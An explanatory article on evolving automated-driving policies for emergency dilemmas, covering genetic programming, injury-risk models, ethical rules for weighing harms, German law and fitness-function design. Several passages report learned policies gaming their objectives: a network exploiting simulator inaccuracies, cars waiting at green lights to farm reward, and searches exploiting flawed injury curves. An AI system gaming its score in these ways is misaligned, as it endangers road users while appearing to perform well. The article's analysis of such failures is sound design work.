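# Evolving driving policies for hazardous situations, and checking that they are safe

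## What an evolved driving policy is

A driving policy is the rule or program that turns what an automated car perceives into an action. The action may be a manoeuvre, such as stopping or changing lane, or a direct command to the steering, throttle and brakes. An evolved driving policy is produced by evolutionary search. Engineers generate a population of candidate policies, run each in a simulator and score the results. They then keep the better candidates, vary and recombine them, and repeat the process, often for hundreds of generations. The vocabulary (population, generation, fitness, crossover) comes from biology, but the procedure is a form of optimisation and works on anything a computer can alter and score.

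The hardest situations for any policy are hazardous dilemmas, in which every available action puts someone at risk. For example, a child runs out between parked cars. Full braking may not stop the car in time, a motorcyclist is following closely, and there is an oncoming van in the next lane. An engineer can write a rule for that exact scene, but the rule may not suit a scene with a cyclist instead of the van, a wet road, or a second child. Evolutionary search can produce one policy from many such scenes, provided someone can simulate them and rate how bad each outcome is.

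### Where the policy sits in the car

Engineers commonly divide an automated car's software into stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. In the scene with the child, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. Perception software finds a child, a van and a motorcycle in the data, each with a position and a speed. Prediction software estimates where each will be over the next few seconds, planning software decides what the car will do, and control software operates the actuators.

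*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into route planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (whether to follow, yield or change lane) and trajectory planning (exactly where the car should be at each moment of the next few seconds). It treats trajectory planning as an optimisation problem, in which the planner looks for the steering and acceleration inputs that minimise a cost added up over the time steps, subject to the physics of the vehicle, the limits of its actuators and the requirement that it stay in free space. Control then turns the result into throttle, brake and steering commands and corrects tracking errors (*A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, 2024). The names of these parts vary, and *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) calls the unit that chooses manoeuvres the "behavioral executive".

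An evolved policy can work at either level. A policy that chooses manoeuvres outputs "brake" or "swerve left" and leaves the execution to other software. A policy that controls the wheels outputs numbers many times a second and has to handle tyre grip and brake delay. The level matters when judging claims about a policy. If the simulator executes every swerve perfectly, a manoeuvre-level policy may score well by choosing swerves that no real car could complete. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers mostly use learned policies to choose manoeuvres, with conventional methods underneath as a safety layer.

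Some systems replace the stages with a single neural network that maps sensor data to driving commands. Kapse traces this end-to-end design to ALVINN, a 1989 network that steered from camera images and a laser range finder. Genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary search in which the candidates are programs, fits more easily into a staged system because a short program needs a short list of meaningful inputs, such as distance and speed, which a perception stage can supply.

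### One generation of the search

*Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) gives a complete version of the loop with all its settings. Its three small test problems were driving an underpowered car up a hill, balancing a pole on a cart, and running a simulated industrial plant. None involves traffic, but the same steps apply to it.

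The search begins with random programs, which the computer builds as trees. For each tree, it picks a function for the root (an arithmetic operation, a comparison, a logical operator or an "if"), then adds functions to the branches until every branch ends in a constant or an input variable. Hein and colleagues capped the depth at five and randomised the length of each branch so that the first generation would not consist only of small programs.

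Next comes simulation. Each program runs from the same fixed set of starting states, 1,000 of them in the pole-balancing task. A driving study would use scenarios in their place, meaning fully specified traffic situations that a simulator can run. At every time step the program receives a reward or a penalty, and its fitness is the average over starting states of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

where r₁ is the reward after the first step, T is the number of steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the pole, T was 100 and γ was 0.97, so the last reward carried about 5% of the weight of the first.

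In this version, the computer selects programs by tournament, drawing three at random and choosing the one with the highest fitness. A mediocre program can still win if the other two are worse, which keeps some variety in the population. The next generation is made up in fixed proportions: 45% offspring of two tournament winners, 5% unchanged copies of winners, 10% algebraically simplified versions of existing programs, 10% good programs with adjusted constants, and 30% entirely new random programs. The share of new random programs is high. Hein and colleagues found that smaller populations run for more generations very often settled too early on a poor solution, and they suspected a lack of diversity.

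The loop stops when it meets a criterion that the engineers set beforehand. Here they chose a limit of 1,000 generations because later generations brought no substantial improvement. The search returned the best program at each level of complexity, and the engineers then had to decide how much performance to give up for a shorter formula.

Testing a thousand programs on a thousand starting states in each of a thousand generations requires about a billion simulated runs for the pole task alone. Simulating a pole on a cart takes little computing, but if a traffic scenario took one second, a billion of them would occupy a single processor for more than thirty years. A driving study therefore has to use fewer scenarios, smaller populations, many machines or a cruder simulator.

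### A braking program and its offspring

Take a program for emergency braking with two inputs, the gap to the obstacle in metres and the closing speed in metres per second, and one output, the brake force from 0 (none) to 1 (full). At the root of its tree stands an "if" with three branches. The left branch holds the condition: a "less than" sign, under which hang the gap divided by the closing speed on one side and the constant 2.0 on the other. The middle branch holds 1.0 and the right branch 0.0. Read from the root down, the tree becomes:

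*if gap ÷ closing speed < 2.0, brake at 1.0; otherwise brake at 0.0*

So the car brakes fully once it is less than two seconds from impact. Call this the two-second program. Suppose the population also contains a fifteen-metre program:

*if gap < 15, brake at 0.6; otherwise brake at closing speed ÷ 100*

Crossover cuts a branch from each parent and swaps the pieces. If both cuts fall on the right-hand branch, the offspring are:

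*if gap ÷ closing speed < 2.0, brake at 1.0; otherwise brake at closing speed ÷ 100*

*if gap < 15, brake at 0.6; otherwise brake at 0.0*

The offspring with the two-second condition now slows down before the emergency, using a fifth of its braking force at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It also does this for an obstacle 300 metres away, which may be unpleasant for passengers and following traffic. The offspring with the fifteen-metre condition is dangerous because, at that speed, a car braking at 0.6 needs about 40 metres to stop, even on a dry road. Nobody has to foresee these results, because the simulator runs both offspring and selection for further breeding is based on their scores.

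Mutation changes a single program. Hein and colleagues replaced constants with values drawn from a normal distribution centred on the old value, with a standard deviation of a tenth of that value, and kept the best altered copy only if it scored higher than the original. Other versions of genetic programming replace a whole branch with a random one. If mutation changes the 2.0 in the two-second program to 2.3, a car travelling at 20 metres per second starts braking 46 metres from a stationary obstacle instead of 40. On a wet road where full braking gives 4.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 44 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second under the original program and stops in time under the mutant. On a dry road both programs avoid the collision, so the mutation helps only if the scenarios include wet roads.

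### Other ways to make a policy

Engineers can also write the rules by hand. Hu and colleagues rate rule-based planning as fully explainable and verifiable, but note that it is only as safe as its rules are complete. Hand-written rules remain the sensible choice when the situations are few and well understood.

In imitation learning, a model learns to reproduce recorded human driving. It suits ordinary traffic, which has been recorded in enormous quantities. Emergencies are rare in those recordings. A model that drifts slightly off the human's path also soon ends up in situations absent from its training data, a problem known as covariate shift.

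Reinforcement learning does not need human examples. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, receives rewards and penalties, and changes to collect more reward. Evolutionary search is broadly similar (Hein and colleagues present their method as a kind of reinforcement learning), but it changes the policy differently. Reinforcement learning on neural networks follows a gradient, an estimate of how a small change in each of the network's numbers would alter the expected reward. This scales to networks with millions of parameters, but it requires a policy made of smoothly adjustable numbers. The two-second program is a poor candidate because changing 2.0 to 2.001 usually has no effect, and no small adjustment adds a branch. Evolutionary search needs only the score, so it can rearrange a program's structure and use a score that counts collisions or takes a worst case.

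The other attraction is that a person may be able to read the evolved policy. In the pole-balancing task, Hein and colleagues compared evolved formulas with a neural network that would have had a complexity of 2,471 on their scale, which counts the parts of a formula and weights some more heavily. Formulas of complexity 13 and above did almost as well as the network in the learned model that served as the simulator (a median penalty of 27.5 or less, against 27.1). On the true dynamics of the pole, the median formula of complexity 11 or more did better than the network. The researchers attribute this to the network exploiting inaccuracies in the model, which the simpler formulas had less freedom to do. Formulas evolved to copy the network's actions did worse than those evolved for the outcome itself. It would be rash to expect the same margin in traffic, which has many more state variables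 than the pole's four.

Evolved policies are not always easy to read, either. *BASIL* (2025) counts neuroevolution, which is evolutionary search over the weights or structure of neural networks, among the routes to understandable policies. That seems generous, because a large network is no easier to read when evolution found its weights. Trees can also grow too large to understand. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites an argument that a deep tree can be harder for a person to read than a compact network. But a reader can work through a program as short as the two-second one by hand and find a fault that a collision count would miss. On a dry road, with braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car slows so quickly that after one second it is again two seconds from impact, travelling at 12 metres per second and 24 metres from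 the obstacle. The program then releases the brake and keeps switching it on and off.

Evolutionary search is therefore most attractive when the simulator is fast, the score is hard to optimise with gradient methods and somebody needs to read the policy. It can also be combined with ordinary training. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used evolution to choose the training scenarios and ordinary training to produce the policy, which reduced performance loss by up to 25% compared with their baseline. They judged that the full procedure took too much computation to repeat routinely, so they distilled its results into a fixed training schedule.

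### Checking the policy, and where chance comes in

Verification checks that a policy meets its written requirements, while validation checks that those requirements, and the behaviour that follows from them, are adequate for real roads. Suppose the requirement is "brake fully whenever impact is less than two seconds away". The two-second program meets it in every case, as a short proof would show, but still hits the obstacle on the wet road. The program passes verification but fails validation because the requirement itself is inadequate.

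The search uses chance to create the first programs, draw tournament entrants and choose where to cut a program tree, but the policy it produces can still be deterministic. The two-second program, for example, always gives the same brake command for the same gap and speed. A randomised policy instead draws its action from a probability distribution at the moment of decision, so two identical cars in identical scenes may act differently. Whether cars should ever choose at random on the road is a separate question. Policy diversity is a difference in behaviour between several policies, each of which may be deterministic.

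### What driverless services run in 2026

The large services run on neural networks. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was operating in 15 US cities in November 2026, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). California barred its cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, saying they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, and a decoder that uses the output of both to generate trajectories. The company trains this system partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. A separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous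 Miles* (2026).

Tesla and the British company Wayve also train their networks end to end, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla scrapped its older modular code, and its head of AI said one reason was that "codifying human values was really difficult". The Korean reporter 설 (2026) writes in *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나* that Baidu and other Chinese companies favour end-to-end designs that combine lidar with cameras.

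No deployed car is publicly known to run an evolved driving policy. Waymo's two accounts mention none, but companies disclose only part of what they build, so such a car could exist.

*How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) describes the industry's closest precedent for an evolved driving policy, a collaboration between Waymo and the AI laboratory DeepMind. They used population-based training, which trains many neural networks at once and compares them at intervals, in this case every 15 minutes. Copies of the better networks replace the weak ones, with slight mutations to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes after each task. Evolution changed these settings, while ordinary training still adjusted the weights. The network in the experiment drew boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists,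 so it was part of perception and made no driving decisions. It produced 24% fewer false positives than its hand-tuned equivalent while keeping a high detection rate, and used half the training time and resources. Chen says Waymo later applied the method to "many different Waymo models" but doesn't name them.

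## Describing the hazard and the harm each action may cause

Before a search can score a policy, engineers have to turn the emergency into a scenario. They need to specify where everyone is and how fast they are moving, which manoeuvres the car can physically perform, how other people might move, and how badly each person could be hurt. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives a simple way to combine these. For each manoeuvre X, add up over its possible outcomes x

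f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

where P is the probability of the outcome if the car chooses that manoeuvre and s is its severity. In Goodall's example, a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can go off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which works only if the bus driver corrects in time. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severity function the hardest part morally.

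### The scene and the possible manoeuvres

In the earlier scene with the child, the motorcyclist behind and the oncoming van, the car is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) on a dry road when the child appears 13 metres ahead. All the figures for this scene are invented. The brakes take a quarter of a second to respond, during which the car travels 3.5 metres. If the car then brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared, it reaches the child at 6.6 metres per second.

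Swerving reduces the braking force available, because both depend on the same tyre grip. As a rough rule, the square of the braking deceleration plus the square of the sideways acceleration cannot exceed the square of the maximum acceleration the tyres allow, here 8. A car that accelerates sideways at 6.4 can therefore brake at only 4.8. It moves about 2 metres sideways before it draws level with the child, which is enough to miss the child, but it is then partly in the van's lane and still travelling at 10.2 metres per second.

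Published models do not always include this friction limit. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) models a car that must hit either a barrier or a group of pedestrians, and leaves out detailed friction forces. In its illustrative run, the car steers at 8.6 degrees while travelling at 20 metres per second. The equations imply an initial sideways acceleration of about 24 metres per second squared, roughly three times what tyres usually provide on a dry road.

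Whether a crash appears unavoidable also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated car that swerved around two pedestrians, met an oncoming vehicle and ran into a wall. When the planner looked one step further ahead, it found a safe path, but the calculation took 802 seconds instead of 60. Engineers should therefore re-run any supposed dilemma with a longer horizon and a finer set of manoeuvres before using it to compare ethical rules.

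### Where everyone else will be

The child may stop, run on or turn back. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses a neural network to predict each road user's most likely path and surrounds that path with a normal distribution. It calculates the probability of a collision from how much of that distribution overlaps the car's planned position. A single normal distribution is a poor description of a child who will either stop or keep running, because it puts most of the probability between those two outcomes.

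*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada et al., 2026) also treats the other road user's heading and speed as uncertain. It represents each vehicle as a set of overlapping circles, which speeds up the calculation. The circles cover slightly more area than the vehicle, so the method overestimates the probability of a collision. Each pair of circles can have its own severity function, because hitting the side of a car does different damage from hitting the front.

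Some studies assume knowledge that a real car would lack. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) trained a driving policy to limit a risk measure based on that of Geisslinger and colleagues. For the future paths of pedestrians and cyclists, the study used their recorded paths with random noise added. A car on the road can't know these paths in advance, so the policy may do worse there.

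### From impact to injury

The usual measure of crash severity is Δv, the change in speed that a road user undergoes in the collision. If two vehicles A and B stay together after impact, conservation of momentum gives

Δv_A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The lighter vehicle undergoes the larger change. For pedestrians, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, assume that the car does not slow down and the pedestrian takes on its speed, so a standing pedestrian's Δv equals the impact speed.

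A logistic curve then converts Δv into a probability of severe injury. The version that Geisslinger and colleagues fitted to American crash data is

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

where the constants come from the data and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. They fitted separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. "Severe" here means grade 3 or above on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades a person's worst injury.

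Evans and colleagues use fixed thresholds instead, most of them set where the chance of severe injury reaches about 10%. These are 6.9 metres per second for a pedestrian, 7.8 for a frontal crash between vehicles, 10.6 for a rear impact and 5.6 for an impact on the driver's side.

The risk of severe injury in a crash depends heavily on the type of road user. In *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases*, Zimmermann, Llatser and colleagues (2025) analysed German crashes in which the front of a car hit the side of a bicycle or another car. They counted an injury as severe if it led to a hospital stay. At 60 km/h, the probability of severe or fatal injury was almost 80% for a cyclist. For people in the car that was hit, it was about 30% if the impact was on the passenger cabin and below 20% if it was further forward or back. The database contains only crashes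 in which somebody was hurt, so these figures are probably slightly too high.

A pedestrian's injuries depend on more than impact speed. *Impact of Vehicle Steering Strategy on the Severity of Pedestrian Head Injury* reports from simulations that pedestrians suffer more damage from landing than from being hit by the car. Steering during the impact can also increase the sideways forces on the head, according to research reviewed in *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions of Real-World Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Collisions* (2025). A model based on speed alone may therefore underestimate the harm from a swerve that clips the pedestrian.

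The curves are also least reliable where data are thin. The vehicle thresholds that Evans and colleagues use come from belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55, which leaves out children and most pensioners. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) notes that, in one published set of rear-impact curves, the curve for minor injuries fits poorly with those for worse injuries at a Δv above 85 km/h. A search that uses such curves in its score can exploit these errors.

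### The example with numbers

Suppose the car weighs 1,500 kilograms, the van weighs 2,000, and they would collide head-on, each travelling at 9 metres per second. The formula gives a Δv of 10.3 metres per second for the car and 7.7 for the van. The table multiplies an invented probability of collision by an invented probability of severe injury given a collision.

| Person | Braking straight | Braking and swerving |
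|---|---|---|
| Child | 90% × 10% = 9% | 10% × 30% = 3% |
| Motorcyclist | 30% × 10% = 3% | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| Car's passenger | about 0% | 30% × 20% = 6% |
| Van driver | about 0% | 30% × 10% = 3% |
| Sum | 12% | 13% |

Swerving makes the car much less likely to hit the child, but if it does, the collision happens at a higher speed. Swerving also gives the motorcyclist more time to react, because the car slows less sharply. It is worse for the passenger and the van driver.

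### Rules for combining the harms

Engineers still need a rule for choosing one action based on the risks to four people. The main candidate rules give different answers even in this small example. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Braking | Swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | 12 | 13 | Brake |
| Lowest risk for the person most at risk | 9 | 6 | Swerve |
| Least severe possible collision, ignoring probability | 10 | 30 | Brake |
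| Equal treatment (average difference between two people's risks) | 5 | 2.5 | Swerve |
| Total harm with the child's claim weighted 1.5 | 16.5 | 14.5 | Swerve |
| Fair distribution of risk, with equal weights | 18 | 35.8 | Brake |

**Least total harm** is the utilitarian rule. It is easy to compute and treats an injury as equally bad whoever suffers it, but it doesn't account for how the harm is distributed. The margin here is also too small to trust. If the chance of hitting the van were 25% instead of 30%, the total for swerving would fall to 11.5, and swerving would become the action with the least total harm.

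**Protecting the worst off** is a principle from the philosopher John Rawls that engineers have turned into incompatible rules. De Moura and colleagues start with the action that spreads expected harm most evenly, then reduce the largest expected harm as long as nobody else's increases. Under this rule, the car swerves. Geisslinger and colleagues look for the greatest possible harm regardless of its probability. Here that is the unlikely collision with the child at higher speed, so the car brakes under their rule.

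**Equal treatment** penalises differences between people's risks. Used alone, it can rank an action that injures an extra person above one that leaves that person unharmed. De Moura and colleagues tried to avoid this by multiplying each person's expected harm by a measure of inequality and summing the results. In their simulated emergency, the car hit a pedestrian under every rule, at 3.1 metres per second under the utilitarian rule, 4 under the Rawlsian rule and 4.5 under the egalitarian rule. This is weak evidence against the fairness rules, however, because the simulation gave pedestrians and car occupants the same physical vulnerability.

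In **Ethical Valence Theory**, developed by Evans and colleagues, every road user has a claim on the car's behaviour, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury that person faces. Each person also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to favour that person. A "moral profile" settles conflicts between the passenger and everyone else. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) also uses valences as weights in the other rules. In the example, giving the child any weight above about 1.17 changes the choice with the least total harm from braking to swerving.

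The theory's two published profiles give less intuitive results. "Risk-averse altruism" protects the person with the highest valence unless the passenger's risk is severe. The head-on crash exceeds the passenger's threshold of 7.8, so the car brakes and probably hits the child. "Threshold egoism" protects the passenger unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe. The car would hit the child at 6.6 metres per second, just under the threshold of 6.9, so it brakes under this profile too. If the tyres allowed braking at only 7.5 metres per second squared instead of 8, the car would hit the child at 7.3 metres per second, so the egoist profile would swerve while the altruist one would still brake. Evans and colleagues found the same reversal in their 2020 example, where the altruist profile ran over a pedestrian and the egoist profile drove into a wall at 15 metres per second, but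 each did the opposite at 7.5 metres per second.

**Fair distribution of risk**, proposed by Geisslinger and colleagues, adds together average risk, inequality and the greatest possible harm. Because the harm term ignores probability, they shrink it by raising it to a power γ of at least 1. The table uses γ = 1. In the example, the car still brakes when γ is 3 but swerves when it is 4, so this technical setting determines who is put at risk.

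The approach also gives less weight to risks that people bring on themselves, for instance by breaking traffic rules. This could count against the child, who is too young to be blamed. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. Their printed formula for the responsibility term also omits the division by the number of road users that is in the average-risk formula. Engineers need to restore it, because otherwise, in a scene with four people, raising the risk to anyone with a responsibility score above a quarter counts as a benefit.

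The method applies to all driving, including routine decisions such as whether to overtake a cyclist, and sets a maximum acceptable risk that the car may exceed only when it has no alternative. Geisslinger and colleagues tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner left the car's risk about the same and reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The harm to others in crashes was similar under both planners, though there were few crashes. The simulated road users did not react to the car, and the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test.

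All these rules use the car's own estimate of everyone's risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) finds that risk generally looks different from the position of other road users, who cannot know what the car is about to do.

### What the Moral Machine measured

One way to choose between the rules, or to set their weights, is to ask the public. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should spare. Awad and colleagues reported the results in *Nature* in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenes varied in the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were humans or pets, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. People most strongly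 preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences differed considerably between groups of countries.

The experiment measured what people chose in a game, and there are several objections to using their answers as a specification. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, points out that surveys reveal what people think, which may differ from what morality requires. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that people disagree about moral principles, so society needs a compromise between their values. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, agrees that the public must be able to accept the result, but replies that a popular rule can still be immoral, which is a reason to reject it.

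Preferences can also have bad side effects. Evans and colleagues cite Goodall's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists. If it hits the rider wearing a helmet because that rider is more likely to survive, it gives motorcyclists a reason not to wear helmets.

People in the experiment were told exactly who would die, whereas a car has to compare risks, such as a 9% risk to one person and a 6% risk to another. Their answers don't show how to make that comparison, so they are better evidence of which designs the public would find outrageous than of what numbers to put into a score.

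### The dispute over trolley cases

The Moral Machine's scenes are based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Roff argues that such cases mislead engineers, because a car makes a sequence of decisions with incomplete information, whereas the person in a trolley case makes one decision and knows the results. A learning system would also need many training examples of the dilemma, and someone would have to choose the right answer before training. Himmelreich adds that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face such a dilemma, and a car moving too fast to avoid one probably has too little control to choose.

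Keeling replies that trolley cases can be useful even if they never happen. A simplified case can isolate one morally relevant factor, just as the ideal gas law helps to explain how real gases behave even though no real gas is ideal. In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A car can brake and let the crowd be hit, or accelerate into the motorcyclist and save the crowd. Minimising harm would require the car to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is permissible to brake, which suggests that causing harm differs morally from allowing it. The scores in the table above cannot represent that difference, because they depend only on who might be hurt, how badly and how probably.

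Keeling answers the objection about uncertainty by arguing that a decision under risk needs both probabilities and a value for each outcome, and that trolley cases help with the values. This is persuasive, but trolley cases do not help with moral questions about risk itself, such as how much risk a car may impose on a cyclist to save its passenger ten seconds.

Some researchers have proposed algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted action. Keeling also concedes that the critics' objection to these is decisive, because the algorithms assume knowledge that the car will not have and do not fit the way engineers build driving software. For evolutionary search, this suggests using trolley cases to examine what the score rewards, and using realistic, uncertain scenarios to evolve and test the policies.

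### Limits under German rules

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing rules for these situations. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry published 20 guidelines. The ninth prohibits, in unavoidable accidents, ["any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)"]. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help create the risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved. Under the eighth guideline, genuine choices between one life and another cannot be standardised in advance in an ethically unquestionable way.

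Germany put part of the guidelines into its Road Traffic Act in 2021, though the guidelines themselves are not law. Section 1e requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not weight those lives by personal characteristics. Developers should check the Act's current text before relying on this wording.

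These rules exclude the age-based ranking that Evans and colleagues used in their 2020 example, as well as most of the preferences that the Moral Machine recorded. They may allow a ranking by type of road user. Age could still affect decisions indirectly if the injury model predicts worse injuries for older people, which is one reason to leave age out of the model, as Geisslinger and colleagues do.

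The rules do not settle the case of the child and the van. Evans and colleagues interpret the protection of uninvolved people as a ban on driving onto the pavement. They would also require the car to obey traffic law in a dilemma, so it could not cross a solid line to avoid the child. The van driver is taking part in traffic but did nothing to cause the emergency, and the guideline does not specify whether such a person counts as involved.

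## Designing the fitness function

The fitness function scores each candidate's behaviour in simulation, and the score determines whether the candidate breeds. The injury estimates described above are one of its inputs. The search optimises whatever the function measures, so a flawed function can produce a dangerous policy with an excellent score.

### What to score

Collisions matter most, but simply counting them treats a touch at 1 metre per second the same as an impact at 14. Estimated injury is a better measure because it distinguishes the two. It also guides the search, because a program that brakes a little earlier but still hits a child scores slightly better than one that brakes later. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which gives advice on evolving code for computer systems, recommends smooth scoring functions for this reason.

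Near misses provide information that collisions are too rare to provide. Engineers might record a near miss whenever the car comes within a second of an impact. In an emergency, a near miss may be the best result available, so the fitness function should penalize it much less than even a minor injury.

A fitness function that scores only safety favors a car that stays parked, so it also needs to reward progress. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) shows that even progress is hard to define. If the score is the share of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway does as well on average as one that finishes half its trips and declines the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second.

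Comfort usually means low acceleration and low jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The weight on comfort must be small enough that braking fully for a child always gives a better fitness score. If the car may break a minor traffic rule to avoid a collision, the penalty for breaking that rule must also be small enough that avoiding the collision gives a better score.

The discounted sum from the pole-balancing example is a poor choice for driving, because a crash late in the run would count far less than one at the start. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting when they judge whether a reward function ranks whole trips correctly.

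### The price of a crash

The most common way to combine the measurements is a weighted sum. Suppose policy A averages 100 points for progress and crashes in 1% of runs, while policy B averages 95 and never crashes. If each crash subtracts c points, A's expected score is 100 − 0.01c, so B scores higher only if c is more than 500. With a penalty of 100, A still scores higher, even though a crash cancels a whole trip's progress.

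Even 500 is far too low for a real car, as a test by Knox and colleagues shows. It compares a completed trip, a car that stays parked, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway. The engineer looks for the probability of success p at which the function rates driving and staying parked equally:

G(parked) = p · G(completed) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Here G is the total score. If a completed trip earns 100, a parked car 0 and a crash halfway 50 − 500 = −450, then p is about 0.82. Driving scores higher on average than staying parked even if 17% of trips end in a crash. On a 10-kilometre route, the break-even point is one crash every 50 kilometres. In this example, that distance is always c ÷ 100 times the length of the route, so raising it to 500,000 kilometres would require a crash penalty c of 5 million points.

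Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. Nine gave enough detail to test their reward functions. Seven of the nine functions scored crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked. Even the most cautious would have accepted driving that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where this comparison is unfair.

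A low crash penalty can be useful early in the search. If the first candidates all drive badly, a realistic penalty makes staying parked the best option, and the search may never get past it. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from better policies, or starting with a low penalty and raising it as the driving improves. In an evolutionary search, engineers who raise the penalty also have to rescore the surviving candidates, because their old scores would give them an unfair advantage over new candidates.

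Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded a style of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Knox and colleagues advise scoring outcomes instead, because such habits are sometimes wrong. A policy that has learned to stay in its lane may fail to swerve when it should.

Weights are often arbitrary. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their reward functions by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. One alternative is to express everything in money, which gives the weights a common unit. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. However, using money does not settle whether adding up harm to different people is fair.

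### Priorities, constraints and trade-offs

A strict priority order compares candidates on the most important measure and uses the next one only to break ties. If crashes come first, one fewer crash in 10,000 runs outweighs any amount of progress, and if every moving candidate crashes at least once, a candidate that stays parked ranks first. Sorting crash rates into bands, and treating candidates in the same band as tied, reduces both problems.

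A hard constraint rejects any candidate that breaks it, for instance by hitting someone in a scenario where a reference policy avoids the collision. At the start of a search almost every candidate fails, so engineers also need a way to rank the candidates that fail.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, combine constraints with a simple score for progress. In their reinforcement learning system, the car earns at each time step

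RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

where RC is the percentage of the route covered in that step. Each p is normally 1 and falls when the car breaks a soft rule such as the speed limit. A collision ends the run and incurs the penalty T. An older reward function, which added up terms such as speed and position, had taught some cars to wait at green lights, because they could collect easy points for standing still at the next red. A route is worth at most 100 points under the new formula, so waiting earns nothing.

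With small training batches, cars trained on the simpler reward had a lower driving score (route completion, reduced for each infraction) than cars trained on the older reward, 21 against 34. With batches four times as large, cars trained on the simpler reward scored 38, and those trained on the older one scored 2.

The reward used by Jaeger and colleagues would need changes before it could serve as a fitness function for emergencies. As printed, it subtracts a penalty, T, of only 1 point for a collision, so a car that crashes halfway along its route earns 49 points, while a car that never moves earns 0. They kept T small so that cars would not learn early in training to stay still.

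Multi-objective search postpones the choice of weights. Its best-known algorithm is NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. One policy "dominates" another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Policy B dominates one that scores 90 and crashes in 0.5% of runs, but neither A nor B dominates the other.

In each generation, NSGA-II pools parents and offspring and puts all undominated candidates into a first front. It then finds the undominated candidates among the rest to form the next front, and repeats this until it has ranked every candidate. It fills the next generation front by front. If the last front doesn't fit, the algorithm favours the candidates whose scores differ most from their neighbours' scores, which preserves a range of trade-offs.

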